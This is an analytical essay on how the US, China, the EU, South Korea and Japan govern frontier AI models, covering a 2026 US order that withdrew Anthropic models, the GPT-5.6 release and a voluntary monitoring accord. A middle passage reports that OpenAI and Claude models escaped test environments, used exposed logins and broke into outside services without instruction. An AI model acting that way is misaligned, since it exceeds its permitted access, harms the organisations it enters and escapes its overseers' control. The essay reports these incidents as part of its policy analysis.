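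Members of Congress also asked in a letter whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act describes for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

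### Anthropic's options and the terms of release

Anthropic could not evade the order by moving the activity abroad, as companies sometimes do to evade regulation, because the letter restricted sending the models out of the country. To serve only Americans, it would have needed a way to check citizenship, and it would still have had to lock out some of its own engineers. Rozenshtein observes that these may have included people it needed to repair the flaw. It could have applied for licences, but only to the same department that wanted the models withdrawn.

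Anthropic chose to obey the order, dispute the government's reasons in public and negotiate. It could also have gone to court, but even a strong case takes time, and the company was already fighting the Pentagon over the supply-chain designation. Another firm, Legion Legaltech, did sue over the order on June 23, a week before the government lifted it.

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune. He lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Mythos stayed limited to approved American organisations. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to coordinate on future models, report malicious activity and actively look for security risks. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls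 if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupts more harmless programming work. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought the old safeguards were that strong, the new ones can hardly be the only reason the government changed its mind. Anthropic also offered early access to new models, staff to work beside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government research. Regulators would then depend partly on the company's own computing power to inspect it.

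A leading developer had little leverage in the short run. Anthropic could not keep its best product on sale for even one evening against the government's wishes. But a long ban would have been difficult for the government too. Rozenshtein thought it might shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The administration was also promoting exports of American AI, and in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the order had made that strategy irrelevant.

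At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France also warned Trump that a country able to "turn off the switch" would hurt its own AI companies, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Fable on a major coding leaderboard and which customers would be able to run without American permission. These pressures came from the value of the American industry as a whole, so only part of the leverage that helped Anthropic was its own. Anthropic also gave up less than its concessions suggest, because it had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, and only days before the letter came, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

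The government wrote to Anthropic, whose managers would have faced American penalties for disobeying. It did not use its control of compute. It seized no chips and gave no orders to the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models. The letter would probably have worked just as well if the servers had been in Norway.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on June 26. Instead, at the government's request, it gave them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as objecting to this process becoming "the long-term default". CNA reports that Sam Altman accepted the need for extensive safety tests but said on X that he disliked "the government picking the customers". On July 8 the administration cleared a broad release.

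No law required OpenAI to agree. A company in its position compares the cost of accepting a request, k, with the loss L that it would suffer from a forced shutdown, multiplied by the chance q that a refusal leads to one. It accepts if

k < q × L

OpenAI waited 12 days for clearance, and Anthropic had lost Fable for 19. If a day of limited release is half as damaging as a day of complete shutdown, OpenAI's wait was equivalent to 6 days of shutdown. Accepting a request then makes sense if q, the probability that refusing leads to a shutdown like Anthropic's, is above 6/19, or about 32 percent. Before June 12, q was close to zero because nobody had used export law in this way. Afterwards, a developer could easily have put it above one in three. A single order can therefore get developers to comply with later requests without the government using its legal power again.

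Critics on the left and right concluded that the programme isn't really voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as involuntary preapproval. Both descriptions fit the two cases in June, but two cases in one month don't amount to a stable system.

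Executive Order 14409 had promised a framework that might have settled what companies had to do. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and then refused to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether companies may share covered models with foreign governments. De Mooy (2026) accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the tests may have to stay secret. But the government long published the key lengths that triggered export rules for encryption, and it could similarly publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review.

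### The Hugging Face intrusion and the Joint Commitment

Less than two weeks after GPT-5.6 was cleared, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without being told to. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) identifies one of them as a pre-release version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) reports that the models moved around the internet unchecked for four days, used exposed logins to enter at least four other services, and targeted a customer of another AI company.

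The incident exposed a gap in the June review. The government had focused on what outsiders might do with a model after its release, but this damage came from a company's own tests. A developer that gave officials 30 days' access before release could still have had the same accident months earlier. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act the same week. Over the following weeks, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta also reported an incident.

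The administration's answer was voluntary. On September 29 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House also calls its accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers of control:

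- The company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the document morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It gives no official the power to inspect or stop a model, though its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the three largest owners of AI compute, have not signed the document.

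The first deadlines came out of a meeting on December 3 with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The Standard quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board committee's first review by that date. There is no deadline for finishing the audits. The deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has taken the first steps, but they are much less useful for judging whether its models are safe.

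### Three readings of the changes

The change of president explains the January 2025 revocation. Models had become more capable since 2023, so a government that reacted only to danger would have kept the duty to report. But only the first of the six changes between rows of the table came with a new president. Trump's administration promised to leave the industry alone, rejected a review it thought too strict, adopted a milder one while disclaiming licensing, and ten days later forced a company to withdraw two models. Republicans held the presidency and Congress throughout, so party control alone can't explain any of these reversals.

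Contests between factions explain more. The blog post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* interprets the June 2 order as a victory for officials concerned with safety over Sacks and others who wanted faster development. The order gave the central decision to the NSA, and an intelligence chief leads the later task force, which fits a shift of influence away from technology investors. However, Sacks reportedly helped to stop the stricter draft in May, then defended the far more coercive order of June 12. He may have seen an emergency as different from a standing review, or he may have objected less to intervention when it was aimed at Anthropic. Knowing which faction was ahead on June 2 would not have been enough to predict the later order.

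Hostility to Anthropic probably played some part. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But two weeks later the government also restricted GPT-5.6, made by OpenAI, with which it was on much better terms. It sent OpenAI a request rather than the kind of order it gave Anthropic, but OpenAI also agreed when asked. These two cases therefore don't show whether the government was punishing Anthropic for old quarrels or for refusing that day.

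Growing AI capability best explains why Washington returned to testing in 2026. Mythos Preview appeared in April, the new CAISI agreements followed in May, and Trump's order came in June and covered the same hacking abilities that had caused the alarm. Within a year and a half of revoking Biden's order, Trump had gone back to asking developers to tell the government what their models could do before release. This is what we would expect if growing danger leads administrations of both parties to adopt similar policies.

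The measures were not proportionate to the danger. A bypass of Fable's safeguards that gave attackers little new capability led to a worldwide shutdown within days, while a break-in by OpenAI models acting without instructions led to a voluntary pledge ten weeks later. One reason may be that Fable was already on sale to the public and could be withdrawn, whereas OpenAI's models were still in a laboratory. But the government could have demanded outside inspection of laboratories and did not. Controls also loosened at the end of June, although the models were as capable as before and only the safeguards had changed.

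Companies shaped much of this oversight. Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 was reportedly critical to reassuring the industry. The Joint Commitment lets each company choose its own auditor. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had earlier proposed an industry body modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers, and Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites a report that Mark Zuckerberg told Trump in a private call that a national regulator was a flawed idea. It also describes a leaked bill that Anthropic had shared with lawmakers. The bill would have let companies pay their own evaluators and would have set a very high bar for blocking a model. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it.

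But companies could not prevent the order of June 12 or open GPT-5.6 on schedule. They seem to have more influence over standing rules than over emergency decisions, probably because officials draft standing rules over weeks, with the companies taking part. Amazon was the only company that affected the emergency, and its warning helped shut down a product of a firm it had invested in. It had that influence because its staff could find the flaw and the Treasury secretary would listen to its chief executive.

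The concentration of resources matters in all three readings, but it doesn't explain why any change happened when it did. The companies were few and American, so Washington could deal with the industry by calling six executives and could remove a leading model from the world market with one letter. This was equally true in 2025, when the administration chose not to intervene.

### Regulation by presidential bargaining

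The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call it "presidential regulation" when the White House presses companies one by one and settles terms with them informally. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Meyer and Sitaraman consider this less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules.

The best argument for acting without a statute is speed. California took more than a year and a half to get from its first frontier AI bill to a weaker law, and Congress has passed nothing. If Fable had really given the public a cyber weapon, a government that waited for a statute would have acted too late. Officials can also act on classified information and undo a mistake in weeks, whereas a badly chosen threshold may stay in a statute for years. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian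 Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation.

The objections mostly concern what happens after the emergency. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the government and Anthropic negotiated their terms in private, so the next company has no guidance on how to avoid the same treatment. Because Anthropic settled quickly, the courts had almost no time to rule on whether the order was lawful, and the government can use the same doubtful legal theory again.

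Discretion also invites favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excludes its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders could not detect it if the criteria were secret. Just Security argues that large companies confident of their access may prefer such a system to a comprehensive law, because they can influence individual decisions while smaller rivals struggle to get access. Zuckerberg's reported call is consistent with that argument, but Anthropic's request for a statutory process with clear and fair rules, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), is not. Anthropic had just lost out from a discretionary decision, however, so it had an obvious reason to want less discretion.

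The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional power to overrule him. An administration could still act in an afternoon, but it would have to defend its reasons afterwards. Such a law would be hard to enact because the president can already have a model withdrawn by sending a letter, so he has little reason to sign a bill that attaches conditions to doing it.

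## China, the European Union and other countries compared

If compute and talent shape how countries govern frontier AI, comparing countries is more likely to show it than following American policy over time, because these resources differ far more between countries than within one country over three years.

### A test on eight countries

Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, come closest to testing the resource explanation with numbers. They ask why some states concentrate AI governance in central government while others share it with local governments, companies and researchers. Their three explanatory conditions are income per head, research capacity and ethical risk. Research capacity combines articles, patents, AI systems, supercomputers and private investment, so it is a rough stand-in for talent and compute. Ethical risk combines reported AI incidents with gaps in internet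 access, which can bias training data.

Eight countries are too few for a regression, so Sun and Chen used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis (fsQCA). This method treats each condition as a set, such as "countries with strong research capacity", and scores how far each country belongs to it, from 0 (fully outside) to 1 (fully inside). A country that scores above 0.5 is more inside the set than outside it.

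| Country | High income | Strong research | High ethical risk | Decentralised governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| China | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Germany | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| France | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Singapore | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| India | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Brazil | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Russia | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

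Two numbers then describe how well a condition predicts an outcome. If x is a country's score on the condition and y its score on the outcome,

consistency = Σ min(x, y) / Σ x

coverage = Σ min(x, y) / Σ y

Consistency measures how reliably countries with strong research also have decentralised governance. Taking the lower of each country's research and governance scores and adding these up gives 2.91. Dividing that by the sum of the research scores, 3.38, gives a consistency of 0.86. Coverage measures how much of the decentralised governance is accounted for by strong research. It is 2.91 divided by the sum of the governance scores, 3.76, or 0.77. Weak research goes with centralised governance about as reliably, with a consistency of 0.82 and a coverage of 0.89.

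Sun and Chen conclude that rich countries with strong research tend to decentralise AI governance, and that countries with weak research tend to centralise it if they are also rich or face high ethical risk. But income adds nothing to the finding about decentralisation. The method gives a combination of conditions the lowest of their individual scores, and in all eight countries research scores lower than income, so the combined score is the research score. Income also passes the test for a necessary condition of decentralised governance, with a consistency of 0.96, but its consistency for centralised governance is also high, at 0.85. Every country except India counts as rich, so high income accompanies almost any outcome.

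Singapore and France don't fit the theory. Singapore counts as rich and strong in research but governs AI centrally. France is rich and relatively weak in research, yet it is slightly more decentralised than centralised. Sun and Chen explain Singapore by its tradition of central planning and France by its wish to involve many groups in decisions. Both explanations are political, and Sun and Chen added them after the resource conditions failed to explain the two cases. Whether a country fits also depends on where the cut-offs lie. On the unconverted research scale, Singapore scores 0.120 and Germany 0.133, and the cut-off is 0.099. With a cut-off of 0.125, Singapore would have counted as weak in research and fitted the theory.

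### Three conditions and eight cases

Three conditions that a country either has or lacks allow eight combinations, as many as there are countries in the study. If every country had its own combination, the theory could fit any set of outcomes, because no two countries would ever contradict each other. With a cut-off of 0.5, the eight countries fill five combinations and form three pairs:

- The United States and China have all three conditions, and both score as decentralised.
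- Germany and Singapore are rich, strong in research and low in risk. Germany is decentralised and Singapore centralised.
- France and Russia are rich, weak in research and low in risk. France is just on the decentralised side and Russia is the most centralised of all.

Only these three pairs can show that something is missing, and two of them split, with one country on each side. Four of the eight countries fall on each side, so a randomly chosen pair would split 57 percent of the time. Two splits out of three is therefore about what chance would produce. The test is crude because it ignores the difference between France's 0.52 and China's 0.97, but it shows that eight cases can establish little.

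None of the conditions covers parties, interest groups or the type of regime. Both split pairs consist of a competitive democracy and a state where one party or one leader has long dominated, and in both the democracy is more decentralised. Regime type is therefore an obvious candidate for the missing condition. But adding it would also separate the United States from China, leaving each of the eight countries with its own combination of conditions. The method would then fit any set of outcomes perfectly, so the fit would not be evidence that regime type matters. Testing the political explanation in this way would take many more countries.

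The measure of governance is also doubtful. China ranks as the most decentralised of the eight countries because Sun and Chen count local AI policies, open models and datasets, developer communities, and the activity of companies and universities. A Shanghai regulation raises China's decentralisation score even though Shanghai's officials answer to Beijing. A country that does more AI research will also publish more open models, whoever governs them, so part of the link between research and "decentralised governance" comes from counting similar things twice.

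Sun and Chen report that their main result is fragile. When they raised the required consistency from 0.80 to 0.85, high income and strong research were sufficient for decentralised governance only when combined with high ethical risk. Only the United States and China have all three, so the stricter result is little more than a description of those two countries.

### Larger comparisons

Stanford HAI finds that national AI strategies are still spreading, particularly among lower-income economies, so a government evidently doesn't need compute to have one.

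In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers compared the latest AI strategies of 56 countries. They scored each text on eight themes, including ethics, regulation, growth and public services. They compared meaning rather than keywords, so two strategies could match even if they used different words. They then grouped countries with similar profiles into four clusters, none of which was an American, European or Chinese bloc. The United States is in a cluster with Bangladesh, Brazil and Ethiopia, and China is in one with India, Japan and Estonia. Countries with vast compute therefore share a cluster with countries that have almost none.

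This counts against the resource explanation only if strategies reflect institutions, and the European results suggest that they often don't. France and Germany are in one cluster and Austria, Italy and Sweden are in another, although the same AI Act binds all five. A country's placement also depends on which document is used. Antoine and Chalmers used the American Action Plan of July 2025, and they say that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have placed the United States differently.

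Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded the goals, methods and principles in 74 national strategies. Governments agree most on inexpensive, non-binding promises, with support for research appearing in 71 strategies and ethical use of AI in 68. They differ much more over human rights and over giving the public a say.

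The most useful of these studies for this comparison is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which looks at individual legal provisions. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) read the laws, guidance and bills of 19 countries and territories and the EU, none of which has a frontier developer. In 101 documents, they found 382 provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Only 85 of them, or 22 percent, are in binding law that is in force. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8, while ten jurisdictions have none.

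None of the twenty has a frontier company, so that cannot explain these differences. Other resources might, since the group includes both Japan and Kenya. Schwab and colleagues ranked the twenty by a score that combines economic weight, compute, defence, diplomacy and other strengths, but found that the score predicts very little about what each has enacted. Their counts are a rough measure, however, because a ban on faked election material counts for as much as a duty to test a powerful model. Brazil's 18 provisions, for example, are in criminal, judicial and electoral rules. The counts also exclude defence and national security, where much of the secret oversight probably is.

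Schwab and colleagues describe a pattern that conflicts with the simple form of the resource explanation, and they leave it as a question for further research. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, which have small AI industries, have drafted some of the most demanding bills, while several countries with bigger industries prefer voluntary schemes. A government with little industry to protect may have less to lose from strict rules. But none of the four bills has been enacted, and a government also risks little by drafting one.

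### Who registers, tests and halts models in China

China has regulated its AI companies for longer than the United States has. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship. It usually writes rules with other ministries. Seven departments issued the 2023 *Interim Measures* on generative AI, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*.

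Under those measures, a company that wants to offer the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must first carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC. In practice, the company applies to the CAC's provincial office, which tests the model before the central office decides. Under an official 2024 standard for these tests, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, which mostly concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse.

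Chinese rules tend to apply based on the size of a service's audience, which makes sense for a government whose main worry is what people read. The EU and several American states instead use the amount of training compute. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) describes draft rules from December 2025 that would require a new security assessment when an AI companion service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These rules would cover a small model with a large audience but not a very powerful model used only inside the laboratory.

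The state can also remove services quickly. In a campaign that ran until June 2025, Shanghai's branch of the CAC had 15 large platforms search for unregistered AI products and illegal voice and face cloning. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that AI companies and platforms in the city took down more than 2,700 AI agents and 820,000 pieces of content. Network operators must report significant security incidents to the provincial CAC within four hours, while New York allows frontier developers 72 hours. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mention AI in a national statute for the first time. They allow fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and the suspension of a business, according to Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million*.

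China has stronger control over the AI that its citizens use than over how companies build it. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services for the public and exempt research and development. A Chinese model that escaped from its laboratory during a test, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026, would not have been registered yet. The Cyberspace Administration of China also cannot recall an open-weight model from users abroad.

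### Chinese companies and the party-state

CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, compares jurisdictions by how much control the state exerts and how much power private companies have. It places China at strong state control and little private power, arguing that the country's large AI companies serve as instruments of the state's plans. It dates this policy to the national AI plan of 2017, which gave companies a leading role in development because officials thought markets would produce results faster. CERRE received support from Amazon and Microsoft for this work, though its comments on China do not obviously favour either company.

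The Chinese state has shown that it can discipline the biggest companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share offering of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before it was due, and several years of restrictions on technology firms followed. More recently the CAC punished ByteDance's Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the rules on labelling AI content (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*).

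But "instrument" is too strong a word. The CAC's first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, would have required models' output to be true and accurate, a standard no language model could have met. After companies and academics objected, the final version in July asked providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and added the exemption for research. Regulators also protect China's leading developers. In February 2026 the market regulator publicised cases against firms that had set up counterfeit DeepSeek websites.

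China has tightened its AI rules since 2025. AI-generated content has needed visible and hidden labels since September of that year. In April 2026, ten government departments issued trial guidelines that require companies to set up ethics committees and outside experts to review the riskiest projects, such as systems able to sway public opinion. A third edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, extends to AI agents and open-source models, according to Mills.

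In October the Commerce Ministry went further and proposed restricting exports of AI technology. The proposal is only a draft, but companies had to start registering covered exports immediately, including those already under way, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). No earlier revision of the export catalogue had required this. The ministry will therefore learn what Chinese companies license or sell abroad before it decides what to forbid.

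China's first AI rules extended an older system for managing online speech, which serves the Communist Party's interest in staying in power. Capability does not explain how they began. China issued its rules on recommendation algorithms in December 2021, before the American chip controls, and its rules on deepfakes on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The loosening of 2023 is consistent with a government that feared falling behind, and a shortage of chips would have strengthened that fear. But the economy was also weak and officials had begun to ease their pressure on technology firms in general, so the chip shortage may have made little difference.

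### The two largest holders

In 2025 the United States and China governed frontier AI in nearly opposite ways. If resources determined institutions, their approaches should have been similar. Chinese companies needed state approval before launching a chatbot, while American companies needed no approval. China has about a seventh of America's new compute, but that gap doesn't easily explain the difference, because the country that is behind should be more afraid of slowing its companies down with compulsory approval.

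Public demand does not obviously explain the contrast either. A survey analysis in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds almost the same average support for regulation in both countries, after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics. The similarity depends on the measure, because Chinese respondents were more likely to give a score of 5 or above. People in China may also answer such questions cautiously. Similar opinions can still lead to very different rules when voters can replace only one of the two governments.

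CERRE argued in May 2026 that federal policy in the United States was moving towards the Chinese model. It cited the 2025 Action Plan, in which the government treats AI as a national race and tries to steer the whole industry, from energy to exports. The shutdown of Fable a month later is an even better example of this shift. The American and Chinese governments can now both keep a leading model off the market, and both prefer to deal directly with a handful of companies.

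However, American officials test whether a model can attack computer systems, while Chinese officials mainly test what it says. The Chinese procedure is more predictable in one respect, because its test standard is public, while the US government keeps its benchmark classified and its framework unpublished. But an American company can sue, fund the opposition and lobby a Congress that the president doesn't control. Fable came back after 19 days of open argument. A Chinese developer that disputed a CAC order as openly would be taking a far greater risk.

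### How the EU legislated without frontier compute

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers. As CERRE notes, the Act's legal basis was the EU's power to harmonise rules for the single market. That power does not depend on having data centres. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" (large models that others adapt for many purposes) to its negotiating position, which it adopted in June 2023.

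That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead, which would at first carry no penalties. France had a new national champion, Mistral, which three researchers had founded in Paris in April. Cédric O, the French minister for digital affairs until 2022, was an adviser and early shareholder. Mistral argued that the law should regulate applications, not the underlying models. Germany had a smaller contender, Aleph Alpha.

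The dispute nearly stopped the law from passing. Negotiators settled it in December 2023 after a session of more than a day and a half. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to supply some documentation, but only providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. Open-source models below that level get exemptions. The compute threshold for presuming such risk was far above the compute used to train any model Mistral had released. Within days, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

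Mistral owned very little compute and was about seven months old when France began defending its interests. Its influence came from what the government hoped it would become, a form of structural power that a table of compute shares would not show. The case also supports a modified resource explanation, in which Europe could pass binding rules because it had so little industry to lose, and governments began to resist once they had something to protect.

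Italy does not fit that account well, because it joined France and Germany without having a comparable developer. The resistance changed the rules but did not prevent them, and EU governments unanimously approved the final text in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. This annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard people defend Mistral as a guarantee of independence from American companies.

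### The code of practice and the Brussels effect

The Act leaves the details of the frontier duties to a voluntary code of practice. Nearly 1,000 participants helped draft the code, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Providers can show compliance by signing it or by other means. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed, but no leading Chinese developer had. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act.

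The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect", expects EU rules to spread only if companies find it impractical to make one product for Europe and another for everyone else. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether AI meets this condition. One view is that it mostly does not, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers extra paperwork. The other is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the code will follow them worldwide.

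The disagreement is about whether a developer would spend more on following the European rule outside Europe or on keeping a separate standard for Europe. Suppose that following the rule outside Europe would cost $5 million a year. If separate documents for Europe cost $1 million, the developer will keep two standards. If a separate European version of the model costs $50 million to train and test, it will apply the European rule everywhere. European rules should therefore have a strong effect outside Europe when they cover training and testing, and a weak one when they cover disclosure.

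Signing the code is poor evidence that a company has changed its behaviour. Anthropic published its first policy on dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google had similar policies long before the code existed, so the code partly described what they already did. Showing a real effect would require an example of a company doing something new outside Europe because of a European rule, and there are few. Anthropic's worldwide watermarking is one. OpenAI's chat history setting may be another. In March 2023 Italy ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about a month. Shortly before restoring access, it let users everywhere turn off their chat history.

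The Italian case also shows the limits of power over a market. A data protection authority with no frontier compute could cut a whole country off from the world's best-known AI service, but users in France kept their access. Companies can also withdraw by choice, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from the EU, saying the rules were unpredictable. Europe can use access to its market to set the terms on which it gets a model, but a company that refuses those terms loses at most its European customers.

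### Delay, American pressure and enforcement

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on AI became law in July 2026. It postpones the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. The official reason was that companies didn't yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. Parliament and the national governments restored some obligations that the Commission wanted to drop, and pressed for a new ban on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented.

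American pressure may have contributed to the postponement. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. But the Omnibus mainly postponed the rules for uses of AI, which fall heavily on European manufacturers, banks and employers. The duties on frontier developers, most of them American, had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on schedule a year later. If American pressure had been the main cause, one would expect the Omnibus to have postponed the developers' duties instead.

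In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also called for a two-year pause in the Act. Mistral signed the code of practice the same month, so it was willing to accept the frontier rules while asking for more time on the law as a whole. The University of Turku analysis links the reform to an economy that depends on small firms and start-ups, which are hit harder by compliance costs. Domestic business and late standards are therefore a better explanation than foreign pressure for what was delayed.

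It is still unclear whether the Commission will use its powers against an American developer, since four months is too short a time to judge. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. Schwab and colleagues cite the political analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. They add that the AI Office's lack of resources could leave companies to decide for themselves what the code requires. If that happened, the EU would have shown that a jurisdiction without frontier talent can adopt binding rules but can do little to enforce them.

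### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan are useful to compare because their circumstances are similar. Both are rich democracies and American allies that import most of their AI chips and have no developer at the frontier. Schwab and colleagues rank Japan third and South Korea fourth in national strength.

| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | AI Basic Act, passed December 2024 | AI Promotion Act, passed May 2025 |
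| Provisions found | 16 | 25 |
| Of which binding | 8 | 0 |
| Duties on frontier developers | Risk assessment and safety measures above a compute threshold | None that are enforceable |
| Means of enforcement | Orders and fines | Guidance, requests for information, publicity |

South Korea is the only one of the twenty to have created, on its own initiative, binding rules that define general-purpose AI and place duties on its developers. Japan has more provisions, but none are binding. Its AI Promotion Act contains no penalties for private companies, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* notes. The difference is hard to explain by resources, because Japan has the larger market and so should be able to demand more of foreign companies.

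Party competition doesn't explain it well either. South Korea's parliament passed its law by 260 votes to 1, less than two weeks after impeaching the president, when the parties agreed on almost nothing else. A better explanation is that the two states usually deal with business differently. Japanese ministries have long governed through guidance that companies expect to follow even though it has no legal force. One expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take such guidance to mean "obey", partly because they want government contracts. This cause is political, but it changes slowly and doesn't depend on who won the last election.

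The South Korean and Japanese regimes may differ less in practice than in law. South Korea's government thought that no existing model met its law's conditions, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer. Japan's ministries may get more cooperation from suppliers that want to sell to the state. The comparison is good evidence that countries with similar resources can build different institutions, but weaker evidence that foreign companies behave differently as a result.

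### Patterns that hold across countries

| | Who writes binding rules for frontier AI | Who tests or inspects | Who can stop a model, and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Some states; federal officials by order | Federal testers, mostly by agreement | Commerce Department, worldwide if the developer is American |
| China | CAC and other ministries | CAC offices, before public launch | CAC, for services in mainland China |
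| European Union | Parliament and national governments | Developers, with the AI Office able to check | Commission, within the EU |
| South Korea | Parliament and government | Developers, supervised by the science ministry | Science ministry can order a company to correct violations in Korea |
| Japan | Nobody so far | Government institute, by agreement | Mainly the developer |

The last column fits the resource explanation best. Only the United States has switched off a frontier model worldwide, which it could do because the developer was under its jurisdiction. China could probably make DeepSeek or Moonshot do the same, but copies of their open-weight models would survive. The EU, South Korea and Japan could not force any frontier developer to do this, and a change of government in Brussels or Tokyo would not alter that.

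Binding rules follow a different pattern. The EU and South Korea have them without having frontier companies, while Japan is in a very similar position and has none. The United States and China, which have the most compute, took opposite approaches for years. Once a state has a legislature and a market, whether it adopts binding rules depends on how it usually governs and what its leaders want to protect.

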